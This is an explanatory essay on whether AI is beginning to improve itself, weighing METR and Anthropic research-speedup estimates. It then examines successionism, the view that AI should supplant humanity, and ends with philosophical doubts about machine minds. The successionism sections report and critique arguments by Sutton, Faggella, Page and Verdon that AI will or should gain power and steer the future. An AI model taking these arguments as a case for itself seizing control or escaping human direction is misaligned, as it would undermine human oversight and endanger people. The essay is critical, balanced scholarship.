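When r is 1.5, the part in square brackets is 1 − t/2, which shrinks to zero at t = 2, and A grows without limit as t approaches 2. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so something would have to stop the growth before then. When r is 1, ability grows like money at compound interest, which may be fast or slow. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1% grows exponentially without causing a "wealth explosion". When r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

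Anyone who expects an explosion must therefore think that r is above 1, at least for a while. Good did not show that it is. Cunningham and colleagues object to his word "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find, or research may stall for lack of something that AI cannot supply.

They also tried to estimate whether r is above or below 1 for AI research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If so, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, a company needs about twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Each doubling of efficiency also improves the models by about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. For AI to supply all the extra effort, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists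 estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, which would put r below 1 in the simple equation, and progress would slow down unless people kept adding researchers or chips.

Every number in this calculation is rough. The return per point appears to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

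Progress could be fast even with an r below 1. Suppose that each step forward by people and new chips produces AI that contributes another half step, which leads to a quarter step, and so on. The total is two steps, so progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that speed. If each step led to more than one further step, the total would have no limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes this difference mathematically and concludes that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. AI research could also become self-amplifying before anyone noticed a change of pace. If companies shared their improvements, this could happen across the whole industry even if no single company had a strong enough feedback loop.

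### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the trend. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results. The horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had the longest horizon, at about 16 hours.

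The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR tests only software work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon for Mythos at about 4 hours at 80% success. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that a computer scores every task, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that METR took its human timings from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

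These objections apply more to the number of hours than to the trend. If METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, the results overstate every model's ability, but newer models may still be improving as fast as the chart suggests. However, companies find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can check, so models may be improving faster on METR's tasks than on untidy ones. In that case, the trend is misleading too.

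Marcus points out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, which covers more kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and checked which better predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, so this acceleration is not in itself evidence that AI had begun to improve AI. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded in spring 2026 that AI might be starting to do so, but that it was too early to tell.

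### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in an unpublished version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions and calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed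 little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied test results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased models.

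METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. That is some reason to trust the result, since it makes bias towards finding a speed-up less likely.

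The size of the effect is still in doubt. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. They and METR could both be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

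Employees report much bigger gains. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for an earlier model. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. If they were accurate but the company moved only twice as fast, most of the extra work must have gone into tasks that were not limiting the company's progress. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

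Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would hand other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He has a point, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. Even if that judgement is right, a company's pace would double if each step forward led to another half step, so the doubling is evidence that AI helps to build AI but only weak evidence that r is above 1.

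### From assistant to researcher

Anthropic's people still run the research, and AI mainly assists them. To take over, AI would need to be good at choosing and running experiments, which are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Even a million brilliant researchers would make little progress if they had to share the same few chips to test their ideas.

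METR has tried to measure the problem with a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI was better value than people only up to a budget of between nothing and $3,300, depending on the model. This was a single task that people had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that AI was still better at small, cheap improvements than at expensive ones.

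Better AI might get more from each experiment, but economists who have studied how far skilled researchers can make up for a lack of computing have not reached a clear answer. Partial automation could also speed up progress only temporarily. If two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI reduces one process's share to zero, the run needs half as much computing. Further improvements to that process then have no effect.

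Records of real work are the best evidence against AI taking over the research soon. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI completes internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's chart are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

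A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, which would not take long if real tasks lengthened as quickly as METR's. Naam's more serious claim is that real tasks are not lengthening that fast. From June to October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict, so the gap widened. This is only a few months at one company, and researchers may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Still, the researchers' tasks are the ones AI would have to take over, and METR's are a substitute for them. Naam's figures are also compatible with research going twice as fast, because an assistant that reliably saves people a few minutes at a time can speed them up a great deal without being able to replace them.

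Even if AI did take over AI research, it might not become better than people at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such work millions of times, which it cannot do with running a school or negotiating a treaty. AI might therefore improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at work that is hard to score, unless what it learned from the checkable tasks carried over to the other work.

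## The case for letting AI succeed humanity, and the objections to it

A few of those who expect machines to surpass human intelligence also hope the machines will then take over. They argue that this will happen and that it will be good whenever it happens. Richard Sutton, probably the most eminent of them, told an audience at the National University of Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to build, according to NUS News. He still called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

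### Mind children and artilects

The classic statement of the view is *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he forecast, without meaning it as a warning, that "a tide of cultural change" would sweep the human race away, leaving it "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

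In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) writes that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, which evolution took at least three billion years to select. Evolution eventually produced nervous systems that can learn, and he calls learning a faster kind of evolution because a brain can change its connections within a lifetime. Culture evolves faster still, but it depends on bodies that wear out. "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us," he writes (reproduced on organism.earth). In his view, machines could carry on human culture without those bodies.

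Moravec thought of these machines as humanity's children. They would support their parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while the parents faded away. Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, called the last stage the "eventual retirement of humanity". Moravec thought people who did not want to retire could live on by having a machine copy their minds, because he believed that a person is a pattern of activity that survives in any material able to run it. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, whom The New Atlantis also quotes, predicted the end of humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form" but not of humanity. Anyone who thinks a copy would be a different person will see both as predictions of human extinction.

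Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent much of the 1990s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expected the two sides, Cosmists in favour and Terrans against, to fight a war late this century that would kill billions of people. De Garis counted himself a Cosmist. As he described them, Cosmists think a single artilect is worth more than trillions of human beings, so they would build one even if it might exterminate everybody, a risk few later successionists have stated so plainly.

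### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The best-known quarrel about succession was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page said that digital life was the next step in evolution, and Musk worried about what it would do to people. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours human beings over other minds merely because they are human. According to the *New York Times*, they argued at Musk's birthday party in the California wine country in July 2015, though Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates a similar argument to 2013.

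The physicist Max Tegmark heard Page and Musk argue and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). David Price retold the story in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot reprints in part in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In this account, Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to "let the best minds win". Musk has told the story many times, but Page has said very little about it in public, so most of what is known of Page's view comes from Musk and Tegmark.

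The two remarks attributed to Page conflict. Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that equal suffering deserves equal concern, whatever the species. If a machine could suffer, Singer's principle would entitle it to decent treatment, but not to take anyone else's place. "Let the best minds win" awards the future to whoever is most capable. That is much the same principle Singer was attacking, since it would also favor people over less intelligent animals.

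### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, so he knows more than most people about how machines learn. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about succession, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
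3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds, because many of us would say that humanity was still in charge if people with computers in their heads were running the world in 2200.

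Sutton needs the first step because a united humanity could decide not to build the machines. But countries can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. They banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most of them have banned biological weapons, although the Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly broke it. A ban on superintelligence would be harder, because countries would gain more by cheating and computers have many other uses.

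The fourth step is true of humans and chimpanzees but much less true among humans. Physicists do not run most governments, and power also depends on law, numbers, money and the desire for it. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between people is tiny compared with the gap between people and future AI. That is fair, but an AI would still need either to want power or to receive it from people who wanted something in return.

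Sutton's best defence is the phrase "over time". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has a 99.5% chance each year of keeping superintelligent machines from taking over. Its chance of preventing a takeover is then about 61% over one century and 8% over five. If the yearly risk never falls, any protection that can fail will probably fail eventually, so Sutton may well be right about the very long run. But on the same numbers, people alive today have a good chance of living out their lives under human government, and lowering the yearly risk could delay a takeover for a long time.

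Sutton also wants people to feel good about the prospect. In the interview he took "the point of view of the universe" and divided its history into four stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People can make children without understanding intelligence, he said, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change it. This description fits present AI poorly, because developers train a neural network and then struggle to find out how it works, which puts them in roughly the position of parents. Sutton thinks a real science of intelligence is still to come, but a company could reach superintelligence without one.

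Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people should meet this next step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He opposes centralised control of AI based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*). Such cooperation lasts as long as each side has something the other wants. For example, horses cooperated with people for thousands of years, but their numbers collapsed once people had tractors.

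### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, thinks most possible successors would be terrible, and he wants people to work out which ones would not be. He defines a worthy successor as one that would surpass the whole human race in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", as quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. In *Richard Ngo*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series it belongs to as a search for "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

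Faggella also holds gatherings. *Wired* reported on one in June 2025, when about a hundred guests met in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He told them that a worthy successor must be conscious and able to keep evolving and creating new kinds of experience. He cited Spinoza and Nietzsche in support of the idea that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. He also called much of the current race to build AGI reckless.

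The second gathering was an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Sigal Samuel described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave for coming and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

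Faggella's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Some beings matter more than others because they can experience more and can find or create more kinds of value.
2. These abilities grew as evolution led from very simple animals to people, and new goods such as music, friendship and science came with them.
3. Nothing suggests that people are the limit.
4. A conscious AI could therefore exceed people as people exceed a sea snail, and reach goods that no person can imagine.
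5. We should prefer the future with the most value in it, whoever enjoys that value.
6. So if we can build such a being, we should let it steer the future, even if humanity does not continue.

The first premise is common, since most people would save a child before a snail. It becomes alarming when applied among humans, because it seems to imply that a brilliant and sensitive person matters more than a dull one. Most moral traditions reject this, holding that people have equal worth despite their different abilities. A successionist can reply that tiny differences between people don't count while enormous ones between species do, but must then explain how large a difference has to be to count, and why.

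The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition also suggests that moral value follows from capability, intelligence and survival, but a machine could be brilliant, almost indestructible and cruel. The two traits he named in San Francisco are a better guide to what he wants, though neither rules out cruelty.

The last step is the weakest. Suppose that a successor's existence is worth a thousand times as much as humanity's. A universe with only the successor then has a value of 1,000, and a universe with both has a value of 1,001. By this arithmetic, humans are worth keeping unless they are in the way. A superintelligence that left us the Earth and its sunlight would lose almost nothing, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

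Faggella, however, is mostly concerned with who is in control. A being that needed people's permission to do anything they could not understand might never reach the higher goods. This is a reason to let it govern itself, and perhaps most of the galaxy, but not to let it govern us.

### The "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, reached a similar conclusion from thermodynamics. In July 2022, under the name Beff Jezos, he published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The notes argue that life is matter that has arranged itself to capture energy and copy itself, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy faster. In this account, intelligence and capitalism both help with this, capitalism by steering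 resources towards whoever uses them best. The notes conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The movement does not favor human beings over other forms of intelligence. "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life," Verdon wrote, adding that intelligence would have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars. Many people who put "e/acc" beside their names online probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulation.

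The physics behind the word "exponentially" is real. It comes from a family of results called fluctuation theorems, one of which says, in simplified form:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that a process happens, P(reverse) is the probability of the same process running backwards, ΔS is the entropy it produces and k is a constant. A process that produces ten units of entropy, measured in k, is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This is why eggs don't unscramble. But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse. It does not rank different futures or show how fast a process will happen. The physicist Jeremy England, whom Verdon cites, has argued that matter supplied with energy will sometimes settle into arrangements that absorb it well. That is a hypothesis about some physical systems, and it falls far short of a law favouring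 data centres.

Verdon also appeals to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says roughly that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. He concludes that free markets with many competing experiments adapt better than central planners do. This argument has some merit, but fitness in Fisher's theorem means leaving more descendants. Nobody has a duty to help something just because it is fitter in this sense, since a virus that spreads more easily is fitter too.

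### What would happen to the people

Successionists differ widely over what they would accept. Sutton has taken both a strong and a mild position. In 2015 he asked an audience to suppose that everything went wrong and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He later said that human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He told Price that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. But he told Patel that change should be voluntary.

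A person can consistently think that human extinction would be bearable and still want to ask people first. But it is hard to see how that would work, because eight billion people will not all agree, and if a majority consented, the minority would die too. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future. "I personally think this should be criminalized," he said.

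Milder versions scarcely mention extinction. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of Faggella's programme, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that the successor should be a whole civilisation, wiser than ours and powered by AI. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for eventually handing many decisions to AI systems that would revise their values after careful reflection. It argues mainly that such systems would decide much better than we do, and that a future built on something close to present human values would probably miss almost all of its potential value.

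If people went on living well, kept their rights and could refuse changes to their own lives, most objections to succession would lose their force. The loss of control would remain, and Forethought treats it as a serious objection. People who hand over all important decisions cannot easily take them back, so their rights last only as long as the new decision-makers respect them. A mild succession could therefore turn into a strong one without anyone choosing it.

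### How many successionists there are

Nobody seems to have counted how many people hold this view. Price calls it a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him much the same, but also said that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, by a critic of the movement, calls the view "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the share of AI developers who would accept being supplanted at 5–10%, but this is one person's estimate rather than a survey result.

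The count also depends on the question asked. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun uses "successionist-lite" for the people she met who did not much care whether humans stayed in charge. Someone like that might never attend a symposium or defend extinction. Faggella's joke to Carson is some evidence that committed successionists are rare, since their organiser thought they were a majority in only one room. Nobody can currently say how many of the few people who build frontier AI agree with Sutton, though it would be useful to know.

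### From what happens to what is good

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon's notes are an unusually clear example. Even if the universe tended towards futures with more entropy, it would not follow that those futures were good. A reader replied below the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, her death is the will of the universe and her nitrogen and phosphorus will be very useful to younger living things.

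Verdon could make his argument without the physics. One of his points begins "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", and anyone who seeks that has a reason to look beyond the human body. That argument is valid, but it persuades only people who already want as much intelligence as possible, and the thermodynamics doesn't show that anyone should. Sutton's account of the stages of the universe has the same problem. He told Patel that he was just trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel, which is a reasonable question, but the order in which stars and planets formed doesn't answer it.

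### Value to whom?

Many philosophers think that everything good is good for someone. On this view, a sunset on a dead planet is not good, because it benefits nobody. These philosophers would object that Sutton's "point of view of the universe" is nobody's point of view. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase, but he meant that one person's good counts for no more than another's. He was asking people to consider everyone who could be better or worse off, including the eight billion people already here.

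This objection works well against anyone who values entropy, complexity or cosmic progress for its own sake. It is weaker against Faggella, who requires humanity's successor to be conscious, because the higher goods would then be good for the successor.

But the successor doesn't exist yet, and nobody wrongs it by failing to build it, just as a couple who decide against having a child do not harm that child. Killing someone to make room for a happier person does harm the one who dies, and the newcomer's happiness does not compensate her. Strict utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of well-being, disagree because they think a possible life counts as much as an actual one. Their view provides a real argument for replacement, at least where resources are scarce, but it also provides one for replacing present people with happier human beings, which almost nobody accepts.

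### Loyalty to one's own kind

Page's charge still needs an answer. If a machine were as conscious as we are, and wiser and kinder, why should it matter that it is not human?

The philosopher Bernard Williams answered in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent aliens who understand us perfectly and conclude that the universe would be better if they managed or removed us. Williams thought the only question left for us would be which side we were on. He believed that nothing matters to the universe, and that we can be loyal to humanity without thinking humans matter more to it, much as a mother can be loyal to her son without proof that he is the best boy in the school. A reader at Astral Codex Ten noted that most people would avoid a man who hoped to replace every Chinese person with robots, and asked why wanting this for everybody should be seen as merely eccentric.

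Successionists reply that loyalty need not follow biology. Parents love adopted children, and other readers of the same blog suggested that they could love electronic ones too. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AI as our offspring or as strangers. This reply has some merit, because people have widened their idea of who counts as "us" before. But the comparison with adoption is weaker if AI would take what people need to survive, since parents do not usually adopt a child who will do that to their family. Parents also choose only for themselves, whereas an AI company would be choosing for the whole species.

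Patel replied more convincingly that the Nazis were human, and he would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. A successor therefore has to be judged by its values rather than its kinship with us. When Patel suggested giving AI "prosocial values", as one would a child, Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop people from teaching their children to be honest. Sutton's doubt is awkward for his own side, because if no values are universal, it is hard to say why the coming of AI should be good from the universe's point of view.

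An essay in Berfrois goes further than Patel and takes as an axiom that a future has moral worth only if we would recognise it as human. The writer asks what the murder of an individual would mean to a mind that covers a planet. The axiom seems too strict. Many Europeans of 1700 would have been appalled by a society without slavery, hereditary rank or an established church, and they'd have been wrong to prevent it. Forethought worries about locking in today's values for similar reasons. Still, the essay is right that we can't tell whether a sufficiently strange future would be better than ours or just different, and that is a good reason not to commit to one irreversibly.

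### A successor with nobody inside

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared the worst case to a Disneyland without children. A society of machines might achieve technological and economic marvels, but nobody would benefit if none of the machines were conscious.

Page reportedly answered that consciousness would be as valuable in a machine as in a person, which is probably right if the machine is conscious. Verdon says we need not worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. But an unconscious machine that behaved exactly like a conscious one would compete just as well, so evolution would not favor either one. Verdon also suggests that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence reaches a certain scale. Nobody knows whether this is true, and he offers no evidence.

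Faggella takes the danger seriously, which is why consciousness is one of his two requirements. But there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. A language model trained on human writing will produce fluent text about having feelings whether or not it has any. Until someone finds a test, nobody can show that a candidate is worthy, so under Faggella's own requirements humanity must not hand over the future.

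A successionist might answer that even a 10% chance of something immensely valuable is worth a great sacrifice. But the same reasoning is a much better argument for patience. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of getting it right by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom made this calculation in 2003 about colonising space. A century spent studying consciousness would be a tiny delay by comparison.

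### Inevitability as a reason to help

Even if AI is certain to succeed us some day, that is not a reason to help it do so, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to help a murderer. People can still affect when it happens, what kind of AI it is and how it treats them. Patel compared the situation to Russia before the revolution. He said a person could agree that the tsar was ruling badly and that change was coming, and still want to know what kind of change it was before signing up.

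Sutton agreed that some outcomes would be better than others. But he thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because others will want it to go differently and people will fight over it. He advises people to work on their own lives and families, which they can control. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly bad, so he is more open to change than someone who likes things as they are.

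This advice is good for most people, but not for the few who build the machines. They are making a change that everyone else will have to live with, and a parent cannot make sure her children grow up by minding her own business. Urging people to embrace something inevitable is also pointless unless their attitude makes a difference, in which case some of the outcome is still up to them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suspects that the view spreads partly because it makes a frightening future easier to live with, though that would not make it false.

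### Two kinds of humanism

Samuel argues in Vox that people need a new humanism before the successionists win. She told her colleague Sean Illing on his podcast that successionism borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and that worshipping AI is dangerous. A secular philosopher and the pope are among those offering this kind of humanism, though they disagree about where human worth comes from.

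Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that present AI reflects humanity's recorded past. She warns that people who mistake the reflection for a superior mind may stop deciding what to become, which only they can do. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no fixed nature and must continually make themselves. She also objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for outperforming people at economically valuable tasks. In her view, this use of the word reduces human beings to a list of tasks, and replacing them seems sensible to anyone who accepts that description.

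Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. In it he wrote of an "urgent duty to remain profoundly human" and of a magnificence, given to humanity by God and revealed fully in Christ, "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour", as LaPresse (2026) reported. He criticises transhumanism and posthumanism at length for treating progress as an escape from human limits. According to *Pope Leo XIV*, a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life, he sees fragility and finitude as places where relationships, care and openness to God can grow.

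Vallor and Leo would both reject Faggella's first premise, because neither thinks a being's worth rises with its abilities. But Vallor sees humanity as an unfinished project, and she could welcome quite large changes in human life if people chose them wisely. Leo sees humanity's worth as a gift that people must safeguard, and he is warier of any attempt to overcome the human condition. He also rules out ever replacing humanity, whereas Vallor's case against it rests largely on what today's machines are like.

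That leaves her open to a reply from Sutton, who agrees that today's AI learns from human data but expects it to give way to systems that learn from their own experience. Vallor's description of AI as a mirror would not fit such systems. She could still say that people ought to decide their own future, but she would need a different argument to show that the systems had no minds.

Successionists can reply to Leo more simply that they don't share his religion. They can add that people once saw high infant mortality as part of the human condition, and everyone is glad it was overcome. Catholics run many hospitals, so Leo can hardly object whenever people overcome a human limit. He could answer that medicine helps people, while succession would get rid of them.

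He also wants to break "the equivalence between technical power and the right to govern", a point that does not depend on theology. Sutton's fourth step is that the most intelligent things will end up with the power, and he may be right. Page and Faggella's case also requires that those things would deserve it.

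## The case that machines will not match the human mind

Whether machines should succeed humanity matters only if they can equal us first, and many philosophers and scientists doubt that they can. Some say no computer will ever match the human mind. Others say only that present methods will fail, and a few of these critics are trying to build something better.

Most AI researchers take for granted computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation and that the right program would therefore think. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts a more cautious version, that human cognition is a form of computation or that scientists can understand it as one. Yet the paper claims to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind in practice.

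In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts doubts about language models by the obstacle each one proposes. Some doubts hold that thinking is not computation, others that no computer could carry it out, that it would take too long, or that the network is the wrong kind of machine. He finds that the real worry of a surprising number of critics is that no model could learn a suitable program from the data anyone could collect, even though one exists.

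### Dreyfus on embodied skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in 1965 and developed his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols, and he thought human skill was nothing like that. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver simply sees that a child is about to run into the road.
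2. People see what matters because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime among other people.
3. A program has none of these, so somebody must give it rules about which facts are relevant. Those rules need further rules about when they apply, and so on without end.
4. So no such program will match ordinary human skill.

Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs, which never acquired common sense despite decades of work. But a neural network learns what is relevant from examples, so its developers don't have to write it down. Dreyfus accepted that his argument about rules didn't apply to networks, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do without bodies and needs like ours. Language models have neither, yet they are now fairly good at seeing what matters in a conversation. If you tell one that you've locked your keys in the car and are late for a flight, it will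 suggest quick ways to get into the car or to the airport.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a related worry, known as the frame problem. A person who learns something new has to work out which of her other beliefs it affects, and checking all of them would take far too long. Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve this problem exactly, so a machine that handled it only as well as we do would still be our equal.

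Other critics think even abstract thought depends on the body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when we speak of grasping an idea. However, people blind from birth use words like "red" and "glance" sensibly, so language can convey a good deal about experiences a speaker has never had. A computer can also control a robot, so if intelligence does need a body, that is a reason to build better robots rather than to give up on machines. Dreyfus's case remains strongest for physical work, which machines still do much worse than desk work.

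### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, who taught philosophy alongside Dreyfus at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a machine could behave just like a person. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He drew this conclusion:

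1. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, since it also just follows rules for handling symbols.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. But a man who managed this would have a system in his head that could discuss Chinese poetry and make jokes he couldn't follow, and his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether that system understands it.

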